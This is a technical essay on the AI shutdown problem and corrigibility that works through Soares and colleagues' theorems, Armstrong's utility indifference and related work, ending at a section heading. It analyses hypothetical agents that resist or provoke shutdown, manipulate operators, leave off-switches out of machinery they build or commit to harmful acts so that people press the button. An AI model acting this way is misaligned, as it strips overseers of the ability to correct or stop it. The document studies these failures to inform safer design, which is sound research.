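A parcel program could meet all five requirements and still lie to its owner about why a customer complained, as long as it had no incentive to use the lie to influence the button. Requirement 2 covers more deception than it seems to, because many of the lies that "Corrigibility" discusses do influence the button. An agent that hides its real goal also hides the reason to press. The lack of a repair requirement is more serious. If damp corrodes the button's wiring, the program hasn't prevented a press, and no requirement makes it report the fault. In his Google talk, Soares reduced the list to three conditions, one of which partly closes this gap. It says the system should have an incentive to keep its normal work from accidentally damaging the operators' ability to switch it over.

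Meeting the five requirements doesn't guarantee a satisfactory agent. In 2020, Holtman, who restated them and added a sixth, reported a case in which an agent provably meets all six but is still less corrigible than people would ideally like.

Requirement 3 is stricter than the informal definition, which forbids the agent from manipulating people into pressing the shutdown button but not from pressing it itself. Thorstad dropped the requirement for agents about to cause a catastrophe, but an agent that benefits from having the button pressed may also do harm to get it pressed, which is the danger behind Theorem 2.

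### The simple combination

The obvious way to build U is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Soares and colleagues tried this first, with a simple U_S that gives the agent c_high if its final action shuts it down and a smaller number, c_low, if it does anything else. The agent's earlier actions don't affect U_S.

This U meets Requirement 1 for any such pair of numbers. Once someone has pressed the button, only U_S counts, and shutting down scores more than carrying on. The agent will therefore never collect c_low, which drops out of the calculation. If v_N(a1) stands for what a first action is worth by U_N when no press follows and the agent finishes as well as it can, then

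E[U ; a1] = p(no press ; a1) · v_N(a1) + p(press ; a1) · c_high.

The agent can raise this average by doing better work, which raises v_N, or by moving probability towards whichever case is worth more. Requirements 2 and 3 forbid incentives to move probability in this way.

In a 2016 talk at Stanford, printed as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky showed how easily a robot can come to prefer that its shutdown button be pressed or left alone, even when the rewards look balanced. The robot gets 1 for a full cauldron if nobody presses the button and 1 for suspending itself if somebody does. Suspending is easy, but something may always go wrong with filling a cauldron. If the robot thinks it has a 95% chance of filling the cauldron (an invented figure), its expected reward is 0.95 without a press and 1 with one. It then has a reason to "troll the programmers into shutting me down". If it thought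 suspending was riskier, it would try to stop them from pressing the button.

### Theorem 1: a low payoff makes the agent prevent the press

Soares and colleagues proved in Theorem 1 that if an action scores lower on U_N than some default action but makes a press of the shutdown button less likely, there is a threshold for c_high below which the agent prefers that action to the default.

Suppose the default action is worth 10 and leaves a 50% chance that the shutdown button is pressed. A preventive action and a provocative action are each worth 9, but the preventive one lowers that chance to 10% and the provocative one raises it to 90%. The table shows the expected utility of each action for several values of c_high.

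| c_high | Default | Preventive | Provocative | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | Preventive |
| 6 | 8 | 8.7 | 6.3 | Preventive |
| 7.75 | 8.875 | 8.875 | 7.875 | Default and preventive tie |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Default |
| 10.25 | 10.125 | 9.125 | 10.125 | Default and provocative tie |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Provocative |

The proof compares what the preventive action gains with what it loses. It adds 0.4 to the probability that nobody presses the button, and in those extra cases the agent gets 10 instead of c_high, before allowing for the cost. The cost is 1 point, which the agent pays whenever there is no press, so in 90% of cases. Prevention is therefore worth it if

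0.4 × (10 − c_high) > 0.9 × 1,

which means that c_high is below 7.75. The same reasoning works for any cost and any drop in the probability of a press. However small the drop, lowering c_high makes the gain as large as one likes while the cost stays the same, so there is always some value at which the gain is larger.

Penalising resistance in U_N only moves the threshold. Taking another 3 points off the preventive action reduces its value to 6 and the threshold to 1. But if stopping is worth nothing to the agent, the agent still prefers prevention, which scores 5.4 points against 5 for not preventing shutdown.

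### Theorem 2: a high payoff makes the agent provoke the press

Theorem 2 is the mirror image. For any costly action that makes a press more likely, there is a threshold for c_high above which the agent prefers it to the default. In the example, the provocative action adds 0.4 to the probability of a press. The agent pays the 1-point cost only if nobody presses, which now happens in 10% of cases, so provocation is worth it if

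0.4 × (c_high − 10) > 0.1 × 1,

which means that c_high is above 10.25.

The agent gains by preventing a press only when c_high is at least 2.25 points below 10, but it gains by provoking one as soon as c_high is more than 0.25 points above 10. The thresholds differ because the plain U_S ignores how well the agent did its work, so an agent that neglects its job to provoke a press usually loses no utility for the neglect, while one that neglects it to prevent a press usually does.

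Soares and colleagues considered the provocative case potentially very dangerous. An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button has to get people to press it, and people do that when a system behaves badly. With a large enough c_high, the agent might do harm to convince them.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024) thought the danger was manageable. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, they proposed building AI systems whose only final goal is to shut down, with obstacles to shutdown that people remove once the system has done useful work. They granted that such a system might misbehave to get itself shut down, for example by producing disturbing pictures when people wanted cute animals. People would then switch it off and change the next version to make misbehaving less advantageous. One method is a slow shutdown, which first cuts the system's computing power until it is almost off and can do nothing to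 speed up the process.

This answer is reasonable for systems whose worst behaviour people can survive and learn from. It is weaker for the capable agents Soares and colleagues had in mind, which might find that causing serious harm gets the shutdown button pressed faster than showing people a disturbing picture.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems compare only two actions at a time, so they show an incentive but not what the agent will finally do. Some actions of the kind they describe also aren't manipulation. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a subagent corrigible, and this might reassure the programmers enough that they don't press the button. Like the preventive action, this would lower both the chance of a press and the value of U_N, but nobody would object to it. Some manipulation doesn't lower the value of U_N, and the theorems don't cover it.

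*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out that the results are not specific to buttons. Anyone who maximises an average will give something up to shift probability from a smaller prize to a larger one. For example, a gambler who has a one-in-six chance of winning $100, and otherwise wins $10, wins $25 on average. The gambler will accept slightly less than $10 as the smaller prize in return for better odds of winning $100.

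In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved more general versions. His First Theorem covers agents that meet six conditions, among them planning at least one step ahead and having no preference about tampering with the button for its own sake. If such an agent loses nothing by trying to influence the button, it will reliably try to prevent a press when it prefers the outcome without one and to cause a press when it prefers the outcome with one. His Third Theorem shows that an agent that cares about later results will sometimes accept worse earlier results to control the button, and that the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

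Thorstad objected that Thornley's agent decides whether to prevent the button press without anyone having asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, so an agent that took it seriously would assign continuing a lower expected value. In the example, if the request lowered the expected value of normal work from 10 to 4, an agent with a c_high of 6 would no longer have any reason to prevent the press. The objection is sound for an agent whose U_N counts the harm that people are worried about. But Soares and colleagues were designing for the case where the programmers had got U_N wrong. In that case, the request may convince the agent that people are alarmed without changing its score.

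### A payoff that balances the two cases

The agent in the example prefers the default action to both forms of manipulation when c_high is between 7.75 and 10.25. This range narrows as manipulation sacrifices less utility. If the preventive and provocative actions are each worth 9.9 instead of 9, it shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and if they are worth 9.99, to between 9.9775 and 10.0025. A more capable agent can presumably find ways to influence its programmers that sacrifice less utility, so designers who want a c_high that stays safe have to aim for 10.

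Soares and colleagues therefore set c_high to the highest utility that the agent could get by U_N without a press:

c_high = max U_N(a1, no press, a2), over all a1 and a2.

In the example this is 10. No first action can average more than 10, since it brings at most 10 without a press and exactly 10 with one. The best action under U_N averages 10 however likely a press is, so the agent can't do better by changing that likelihood. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to a game with $100 in each of two boxes, where a coin decides which one the player gets. Cutting the blue box to $90 in return for a 75% chance of the red one would lower the expected prize from $100 to $97.50.

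The balance removes the incentive to manipulate but doesn't create an incentive against it. A preventive action that carried no penalty would also score 10, so the agent would have no reason to take or avoid it. The agent also still has little reason to avoid provocation, since at a c_high of 10 the provocative action scores 9.9, only 0.1 less than doing the job properly.

### Why the balance is hard to find and keep

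To calculate c_high, the designers have to know the best that their agent can achieve. They could work this out for noughts and crosses, but Arbital notes that they can't foresee the best plans available to an agent more capable than they are, so they can't scale the two functions to match. If they guess too low, the agent has a reason to protect itself from the button, and that reason gets stronger the more its abilities exceed their guess.

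Even a correct value of c_high can go out of date. The three-step model leaves this out, because nothing happens between the designers' calculation and the agent's first action. Suppose the parcel program has 1,000 parcels to send by the fast courier. It expects 700 to arrive on time, for 7,000 points in all, so the owner sets c_high to 7,000. After 600 parcels, about 420 should have arrived on time. If only 405 have, the program has 4,050 points and expects 2,800 more, for a total of 6,850, so it would gain 150 if the shutdown button were pressed. If 435 have, it expects a total of 7,150 and would lose 150. Ordinary luck can therefore upset the balance in either direction. Soares and colleagues gave a more dramatic example, in which an agent starts out balanced and then wins the lottery, so it has far more to lose by stopping.

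Holtman simulated the problem with a program that runs a car factory. It earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one it makes afterwards. It can always make electric cars instead, for 1 point each. People press the button at the end of the sixth step unless the program lobbies them. It can make 9 cars in a step instead of 10 and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the reward for electric cars made after the press.

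| Reward for an electric car after the press | What the program does before the press |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 | Lobbies to delay it |
| 2.0 | Makes petrol cars and does not lobby |
| 2.5, 3.0 or 3.5 | Lobbies to hasten it |

Only a reward of 2.0, the amount the program was already earning per car, stopped the lobbying. Holtman tested rewards in steps of 0.5, and since lobbying means making one fewer car, values very close to 2.0 would presumably have worked too. He also noted that the designers have to build in the right reward before the program starts. If people choose the reward when they press the button, the program can lobby to influence their choice.

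Thornley gave a deeper reason why no single payoff can keep an agent indifferent to shutdown. His example is an agent that can discover from 0 to 5 facts, either in a short life that ends when the shutdown button is pressed or in a longer one. For a given length of life, it prefers more facts to fewer. Pairing each short life with each long one gives 36 pairs. If the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, as an expected-utility maximiser can, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of these 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other.

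*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* shows that the argument needs only three outcomes. If an agent is indifferent between stopping and a modest result, and also between stopping and a good result, then it must be indifferent between the two results. It would then have no reason to work for the better one, as a useful agent must. c_high can equal the agent's expected utility at the start, but it no longer does once the agent learns which result it will get.

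Designers could try to train an agent to keep the two sides balanced, but Goldstein and Robinson thought instilling the precise weighting would be considerably harder than instilling a plain goal of shutting down. Armstrong proposed having the agent do the balancing itself, by adding a correction term to U_S that changes with the agent's prospects.

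## Utility indifference

The idea of an agent that balances the two cases for itself goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010), a five-page report from the Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong asked how people could keep the power to destroy an AI whose goals they don't fully understand. Arbital credits the report with making the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility.

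### The AI and the detonator

In Armstrong's scenario, someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the slightest hint that it is turning against humanity. The AI will know this and plan around it, for example by taking control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, while leaving its other goals unchanged. It would then have no reason to spend effort on the detonator, which would still work when people needed it.

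Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* added some numbers. Pressing the button triggers a random event, X, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the explosives go off only if X is 1. If the AI tries to seize power and leaves the person alone, it has a 1% chance of failing for unrelated reasons. Taking control of the person first complicates the plan and raises the chance of failure to 2%.

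As an invented example, suppose that p is 99% and that the AI assigns a utility of 100 to holding power and 0 to failing. The table shows each plan's expected utility.

| Utility of an explosion | Leave the person alone | Take control of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 98 |
| 100 | 99 | 98 |

With the ordinary utilities, the AI takes control of the person. When an explosion has the same utility as success, the AI chooses the simpler plan, and the explosives destroy the AI about 98% of the time.

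The adjustment doesn't make the AI friendlier. One reader of the post pointed out that the AI would go ahead unless cooperating was worth more than 99 to it, so people might end up with a lot of destroyed AIs. Another thought the AI would still behave well for a long time, because an alarmed person could do other things besides pressing the button, such as calling the power plant. Armstrong replied that the AI might deal with those other threats first, which would give people some warning, but conceded that explosives weren't the ideal example. The second reader was right about a world with many safeguards, since an AI that is indifferent to one of them still has a reason to deceive people about the rest. The objection is weaker in the three-step shutdown model, where the programmers can do nothing except press the button.

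### Matching worlds that share a history

Setting the two utilities equal by hand would require knowing how much the AI values success. The 2010 report notes that anyone who knew that could simply make seizing power worthless to the AI. Armstrong needed a method for utility functions too complicated for people to understand.

In his first attempt, he averaged the utility of the worlds where X is 0 and, separately, of the worlds where X is 1, then added the difference to the utility of every world where X is 1. Bostrom spotted the flaw. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, two for each of two possible histories leading up to X.

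| World | Original utility | Balanced overall | Balanced within each history |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A, X = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| History B, X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| History A, X = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| History B, X = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the overall balance, the AI gets 1 on average whether X is 0 or 1. But if it learns that it is in history A, X = 0 is worth 2 and X = 1 is worth only 1, so it has a reason to interfere. The parcel program had the same problem when its owner fixed a 7,000-point payoff for stopping and the morning's deliveries then went better or worse than expected. Balancing within each history solves this, because X = 0 and X = 1 are still worth the same whatever the AI learns before X.

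The report therefore groups together all the worlds that have the same history up to X. Let U(E₀) be the average utility of a group's worlds where X is 0, and U(E₁) the average where X is 1. The new utility function, v, leaves the X = 0 worlds as they were and changes each X = 1 world, ω, to

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

If a group's X = 1 worlds are worth 1 and 3 with equal probability and its X = 0 worlds average 10, utility indifference adds 8 to each X = 1 world, making them worth 9 and 11. Both averages are now 10, and the AI still prefers the better X = 1 world by 2.

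Armstrong proved that an AI maximising v makes the same decisions before X whatever the value of p. Before X, the AI can't tell the worlds in a group apart, so evidence can rule out only whole groups. In every remaining group, the two averages are equal, so shifting probability from one to the other doesn't change the expected value of v.

Sorting all possible worlds into these groups is too big a job for people. The AI would do it better, but Armstrong thought giving it the task was potentially dangerous. He showed that the AI can start with coarse groups and split them later without invalidating the earlier calculations. This also gives people a rough check, because the two averages should match for any group they can recognise.

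One reader of the forum post raised a more basic difficulty, arguing that people who know the AI's utility function don't need to adjust it, and people who don't know it can't. Armstrong answered that people can have the function without knowing what kind of world it will lead to, and that his adjustment only requires having it. This is a good answer for an AI with a separate utility function that someone can edit. It doesn't help much with an AI whose preferences are spread throughout its workings, as another reader expected and as is the case with language models.

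### Why a quantum measurement

Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, or failing that, a coin toss in a chaotic environment. A quantum measurement has a fixed probability that the AI can't change and won't revise as it learns more. If the probability of X merely reflected the AI's ignorance, the AI could investigate and change its estimate.

The other reason is a division by zero. An average over the worlds where X is 0 is a sum divided by the probability of those worlds. If the AI became certain that X would be 1, the sum and the probability would both be zero and the correction would be undefined. Armstrong let the explosives fail occasionally for the same reason. The chance of failure can be tiny but not zero, because the adjustment copies the value of the worlds in which the explosives don't go off.

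An AI with this utility function acts as if X could never be 1. A reader suggested producing the same behaviour by giving the AI that belief. Armstrong thought this unwise because a very intelligent AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and if X did turn out to be 1, it would know that something it considered impossible had happened. His adjustment changes only what the AI values, so its beliefs stay accurate.

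### The correction term

Soares and colleagues used what they called a variation on Armstrong's technique. They dropped the random event and balanced a press of the button against no press. *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015) mentions that their version doesn't exactly match Armstrong's.

Their combined utility function is

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if nobody presses the button,

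U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if somebody does.

The correction term, f(a1), depends only on the first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press ; a1] − E[U_S | press ; a1].

If the shutdown button is pressed, the U_N term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The U_S term subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press.

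Soares and colleagues noted that f doesn't depend on the agent's final action, so its definition isn't circular. It looks circular because calculating f requires knowing what the agent will do after a press, and the agent chooses that by maximising U, which contains f. But if stopping is worth 6 by U_S, carrying on is worth 1, and f is 4, the agent compares 10 with 5 instead of 6 with 1, and stops in either case. The designers can therefore work out the final action from U_S alone and then calculate f.

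In the previous section's example, the default action is worth 10 under U_N, and the preventive and provocative actions are each worth 9. The chance of a button press is 50% after the default action, 10% after the preventive one and 90% after the provocative one. Without the correction, the best action depends on c_high, the payoff for shutting down.

| c_high | Best action without f | f for the default | f for the other two | Default with f | Other two with f |
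|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Preventive | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | Preventive | 4 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| 12 | Provocative | −2 | −3 | 10 | 9 |

With the correction, c_high has no effect on the result. When c_high is 6, for example, the preventive action gives the agent 9 in the 90% of cases without a press and 6 + 3 = 9 in the other 10%. Each action is worth its U_N value regardless of how likely a press is, so an agent that gives up a point to change the odds gains nothing in return.

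This improves on the fixed payoff of 10, which also made the default action the best. The provocative action scored 9.9 under that payoff, so provocation barely lowered the agent's score. With f, the payoff falls to 9 along with the quality of the work, so provocation lowers the score by a full point. The designers also no longer have to predict the best their agent can achieve, because the correction uses the agent's own expectation.

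In a longer task, the agent takes many actions and makes many observations, so f needs a bonus and a penalty for every stage the agent might reach. Depending on luck with its first 600 parcels, the parcel program's expected score could fall from 7,000 points to 6,850 or rise to 7,150, and the correction would change the value of a button press to match.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, stressed that the designers must calculate the compensation from the agent's own expectations, even if its picture of the world is wrong. If the parcel program wrongly believes that it is heading for 8,000 points, compensation based on the true figure of 7,000 would leave it with a reason to protect itself from the button.

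### Theorems 3, 4 and 5

Soares and colleagues proved three things about an agent that maximises this U.

Theorem 3 shows that an agent that observes a button press chooses its final action exactly as an agent with only U_S would, because f adds the same amount to the utility of every final action. The agent therefore shuts down on command, so U meets Requirement 1.

Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Let v_N(a1) now stand for E[U_N | no press ; a1], the value the agent expects from an action if nobody presses the button. If one action has a higher v_N than another, the agent prefers it, whatever either does to the chance of a press. The proof takes the two cases separately. Without a press, U is the same as U_N, so its expected value is v_N(a1). With a press, it is

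E[U_S | press ; a1] + E[U_N | no press ; a1] − E[U_S | press ; a1] = v_N(a1).

Both cases are worth v_N(a1), so any mixture of them is too. The agent therefore won't accept any loss in U_N, however small, merely to change the probability of a press, which was the kind of manipulation described in Theorems 1 and 2.

As with the fixed payoff, manipulation that uses no resources still has the same expected utility as the default. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent raising v_N itself by arranging which cases end in a button press, so U doesn't meet Requirements 2 and 3.

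According to Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed nobody would press the button. If nobody does, it also chooses its final action as a U_N-maximiser would. The agent therefore does its normal work, and Soares and colleagues counted this as meeting Requirement 5 on a suitable reading of "otherwise".

The agent's plans can look odd as a result. Suppose the parcel program can spend the morning sorting its stock, which would let it send twice as many parcels in the afternoon. It will sort even if its owner is almost certain to press the button at noon. The program expects the press, but the correction would then give it as much utility as if it had made the afternoon's deliveries.

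### Where the two versions part

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong described his own version, which uses a button instead of explosives. Pressing the button sends a shutdown signal along a wire, where a random event either lets the signal through or blocks it. The designers set the AI's utilities so that it values a world where the signal gets through the same as one where it is blocked. They can make blocking extremely unlikely, so the button nearly always works.

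In *Indifference utility functions*, a later note, the method appears as a single formula. If u is the present utility function and v the one that replaces it, the compensation is

C = E[u | press, change fails] − E[v | press, change succeeds].

The button has been pressed in both halves of this formula, while f compares a press with no press. An agent can usually influence whether people press its button, but it can't influence a quantum event. Soares and colleagues dropped the random event, which simplified the model but removed the protection that Armstrong's choice of X had provided.

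### Cake or Death

Armstrong presented *Motivated Value Selection* at the same workshop as "Corrigibility". He was interested in how agents that learn their values from people while operating might influence what they learn. Such an agent might avoid asking a question, or ask someone likely to give a convenient answer.

His example takes its name from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent gives a 50% chance that baking people cakes is the right thing to value and a 50% chance that killing them is. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask which is right, and it will fully accept the answer.

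Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present values, which are split evenly between baking cakes and causing deaths. By those values, one cake is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the agent asks which to do, it has an even chance of being told to bake one cake or to cause three deaths, for an average value of 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for a value of 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask.

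| How the agent evaluates asking | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| By its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have after the answer | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have, when it already knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

Armstrong called the mistake in the first row the naive version of the problem. An agent avoids it by using its future values to judge its future actions, since one cake is then worth a full point and three deaths are worth three, for an average of 2. But that agent still fails in the third row, where it can predict that asking will leave it wanting cake, which is harder to produce, so it prefers not to find out. If cake were easier, it would go to some trouble to get someone to tell it that cake was right.

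The remedy is a rule Armstrong named "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to assign to each set of values afterwards must equal the probability it assigns now. An agent that is sure it will hear "cake" must therefore already value cake, so it gains nothing by not asking. The agent can still learn, because a 50% probability may move to 0 or 1 as long as the agent considers both equally likely.

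This rule can still leave the agent with a reason to avoid a reliable source. Suppose cake and death are equally likely to be right, and the agent knows that it can produce three of whichever is easier to make and one of the other, but not yet which is easier. If the source is going to tell it that the harder option is right, listening lowers its expected utility from 1.5 to 1. The rule allows this because cake and death remain equally likely to be right overall. Armstrong therefore required the probabilities to balance given any fact the agent might learn, such as that cake is easy to make.

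This condition describes what an agent must be like if it is never to manipulate its own learning, but not how to build one. Armstrong said he didn't know how to do that, or whether such a strict condition would be useful.

### An agent indifferent to changes in its values

He then offered a rougher design that he could write down explicitly, by applying indifference to a change of goals. The agent begins with u, and a signal tells it to adopt v. As with the shutdown button, a random event has a minute chance of blocking the signal for good. If the signal gets through, the agent's utility function becomes

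v − E[v | change succeeds] + E[u | change fails],

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The structure is that of f, with a penalty for what the agent expects under its new goal and a bonus for what it gives up under the old one.

The parcel program had a reason to resist when its owner wanted to raise the value of a late parcel from 4 points to 8, because the change would have made it lose 1,800 points by its old values. Under those values, it expects 7,000 points from its 1,000 parcels. Under the new ones, it will use the careful courier and expect 8,400. The correction applied after the change is 7,000 − 8,400 = −1,400 points, so the program expects 7,000 points with or without the change. After the change, the careful courier is worth 7,000 points with the correction and the fast one only 5,600, so the program switches to the careful courier.

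Armstrong proved that the agent acts purely for u before the change and purely for v after it, and gains nothing by blocking the change or bringing it about. If it could choose between two new goals without reducing u, it would be indifferent between them. It also wouldn't try to make its future goal easier to satisfy.

Armstrong and O'Rourke later illustrated this with a robot at a concert. At the door, it gives wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If it maximises the rewards for both jobs together, it gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. This earns it a reward of about 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to those who look old enough. Once a corrective reward cancels what it would gain at the bar, only the penalties for mistakes at the door matter, and it goes back to judging people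 by their appearance.

Armstrong noted some limits of his design. The agent accepts a change of values but doesn't seek one out. Designers could add a preference for learning new values. The agent would then no longer be exactly indifferent, but Armstrong thought they could calculate the effect precisely. An AI that is indifferent to its off switch might also take the switch apart if it needs the materials, so he wanted designers to combine indifference with more active measures. The agent also ignores its future goals, so it will give up anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain by its present values, which Armstrong thought indifference requires.

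## Where utility indifference fails

An agent that gains nothing by blocking its shutdown button also gains nothing by keeping the button working. Soares and colleagues showed that their agent will leave the button out of any machine it builds if doing so saves the slightest effort, which violates Requirement 4. They also showed that, although the correction term f makes a press and no press worth the same, the agent can raise its expected utility by choosing which events lead to a press. This violates Requirements 2 and 3.

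### Machinery that ignores the button

Suppose the agent is about to start a construction project and will write the software that controls all the heavy machinery. It can include code that safely halts the machines when someone presses the shutdown button, or it can leave that code out. Writing the code takes a little time and computing power that the agent could have spent on the building.

In an example with invented figures, U_N, the utility function for normal work, assigns 9.99 to software that halts on command and 10 to software that ignores the button. U_S, the utility function for shutting down, assigns 0 if everything stops after a press and −1,000 if the machines keep running. The correction term is the agent's expected U_N without a press minus its expected U_S after a press.

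| | Software halts on command | Software ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N without a press | 9.99 | 10 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction term f | 9.99 − 0 = 9.99 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 |
| Total after a press (U_S + f) | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button, because that is worth 10 with or without a press. U_S assigns this choice a very low value, but f subtracts U_S, so the penalty cancels out. If U_S were −1,000,000, f would be 1,000,010 and the total would still be 10.

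Theorem 6 generalizes this. Let v_S(a1) be the value of a first action a1 under U_S if the button is then pressed, and v_N(a1) its value under U_N if the button is not pressed. If one action has the higher v_N and another has the higher v_S, the agent takes the one with the higher v_N, however small the difference in v_N and however bad that action is under U_S. The proof takes one line, because Theorem 4 already shows that the agent ranks first actions by v_N alone.

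The agent still shuts itself down after a press, as Theorem 3 guarantees, and would halt the machines too if it could. But it wrote their software before the press, when U_S had no influence on its choices. U_S also has no influence on the hardware the agent acquires, the processes it starts or the changes it makes to its own code before a press.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* applies this to an AI system that coordinates drones around the world. Its designers want it to land the drones before it switches off, so they define U_S to score a safe landing above a crash. The system still won't give up any U_N value to make a safe landing possible. The guide compares it to a gambler who has $100 to divide between a red box and a blue box, and who puts it all in the red box because the casino will top up the blue box to match.

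Arbital credits the objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, and draws from it the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". It adds that the problem gets worse over time. An agent that keeps recalculating its correction may disapprove of its future self using a different figure, which makes its preferences inconsistent. If the designers avoid this by building the future figures into the utility function, an equal rise in the expected correction offsets any utility the agent would lose by damaging its shutdown behaviour. An agent that can rewrite itself then has no reason to keep its shutdown function.

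Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed a related weakness in their own corrective rewards, which an agent could delete without gaining or losing anything. They suggested subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal. If 99% of U_S were subtracted in the construction project instead of all of it, software that ignores the button would be worth 10 − 10 = 0 after a press, while software that halts would still be worth 9.99. An agent that thought a press fairly likely would then write software that halts.

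However, the agent would no longer value a press and no press equally. If even a safe halt scored −5 by U_S, a press would be worth 9.94 and no press 9.99, so the agent would have a small reason to prevent a press. The adjustment gives some protection for Requirement 4 but weakens Requirement 2.

### Carey's game with a way round

Carey reached a similar result in 2017 by adding indifference to the game about a machine with a possible sign error. The person can order a shutdown at only one point in the game, and the machine can take a path that avoids that point. Under what Carey called a very naive reading of utility indifference, shutting down gives the machine the same utility it would expect from continuing once it has reached that point.

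If the detour slightly lowers the machine's payoff, even the faulty version walks up to the button and lets the person stop it, but if the detour brings a tiny gain, the faulty version takes it, and no instructions from the person can raise the average payoff above zero. A gain is as realistic as a loss, because the machine might find another use for the button's parts or for the computing power the button takes up. Carey added that the detour could also represent the machine removing the components that carry out a shutdown, so this form of indifference doesn't protect shutdown in subagents either.

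Designers could make shutting down worth exactly as much to the machine as avoiding the button, but then the two options would be tied and nothing would determine which it chose. They could break ties in favour of the person's orders. But ties would arise whenever the machine's actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, so it would defer in almost every situation, and there would be little point in making it autonomous. Carey left the problem unresolved.

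The tie is less of a problem for the agent that Soares and colleagues designed, because U_N still ranks its first actions. But that ranking also means a gain of 0.01 is enough to decide what the agent does. In both analyses, whether the button survives depends on which option is slightly more convenient.

### Pressing the button on bad news

The other failure concerns when a press happens. Soares and colleagues illustrated it with a coin toss that is worth 10 under U_N if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent learns the result at the same time as whether anyone has pressed the button. It can watch the toss, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

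| | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | No press, worth 10 | No press, worth 10 |
| Tails | No press, worth 0 | Press |
| Average U_N over the cases without a press | 5 | 10 |

The agent builds the arm. The coin is still fair, but every tails now leads to a press, and f makes a press worth the average of the cases without one, which are all heads. Theorem 4 doesn't prevent this, because it rules out giving up v_N to change the chance of a press, whereas the arm raises v_N.

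*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates half of the mechanism with a casino game. A blue box holds $100 if a hidden coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. A red box holds $50, the average value of the blue one. The player gets the blue box by default and the red box if somebody presses a button, and sees the coin before the time to press runs out. By pressing only after tails, the player averages $75 a game. The construction of f adds the other half by setting the red box's value to the blue box's average over games in which nobody presses. Since the coin landed heads in all of those games, the red box then also holds $100.

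Soares and colleagues compared this to evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to take the action it would be gladdest to learn it had taken. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Managing the news here means acting so that bad outcomes fall in the cases the agent doesn't count, without making good outcomes more likely.

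Fallenstein, the paper's second author, gave a more extreme example in a forum post soon after the paper came out. The agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. If the ticket costs 1 point and has a one in ten million chance of paying 1,000,000, the agent loses 0.9 points on average. But it counts only the case where the button isn't pressed, so it values the plan at 999,999 points. Yudkowsky called this an "infinite improbability drive", because the agent acts as if it could make any unlikely event happen by arranging to be shut down otherwise.

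Building the arm violates Requirement 3. The same reasoning leads the agent to violate Requirement 2 when a mechanism already presses the button after good news. If an arm presses the button whenever the coin lands heads, the button stays unpressed only on tails, which is worth nothing, so the agent gains 5 by removing the arm.

These examples look harmless because the arm is small and the coin is unimportant. An agent that can't reach its own button has to get people to press it. Soares and colleagues pointed out that it may commit in advance to destructive acts whenever something disappointing happens, so that people shut it down in just those cases. It may also realise that its programmers would press the button after an event that U_N rates as very good news, which would give it a reason to alter the programmers.

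Neither utility function deters the agent from the destructive plan, because the harm occurs only in cases that end in a press. U_N doesn't count those cases, and f cancels any penalty U_S assigns to them. For example, a parcel program could decide to threaten its customers whenever too many parcels went missing. If the threats reliably got it shut down, they wouldn't lower its expected utility. The harm would count under U_N only to the extent that people might fail to press. The agent in Theorem 2 does harm to get a high payoff for stopping, and designers could at least lower that payoff. Here f sets the payoff, so no choice of U_S helps.

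Arbital describes a version of the same fault in a different formula. In its example, the designers weight U_N at 75% and U_S at 25%, whatever the real chance of a press. An asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, so the agent seizes the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The cases without a press now contain no strike, and the cases with a press keep their fixed weight of 25%, so the agent behaves as if it had cut the chance of a strike from 99% to 25%.

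### Counterfactuals in place of conditions

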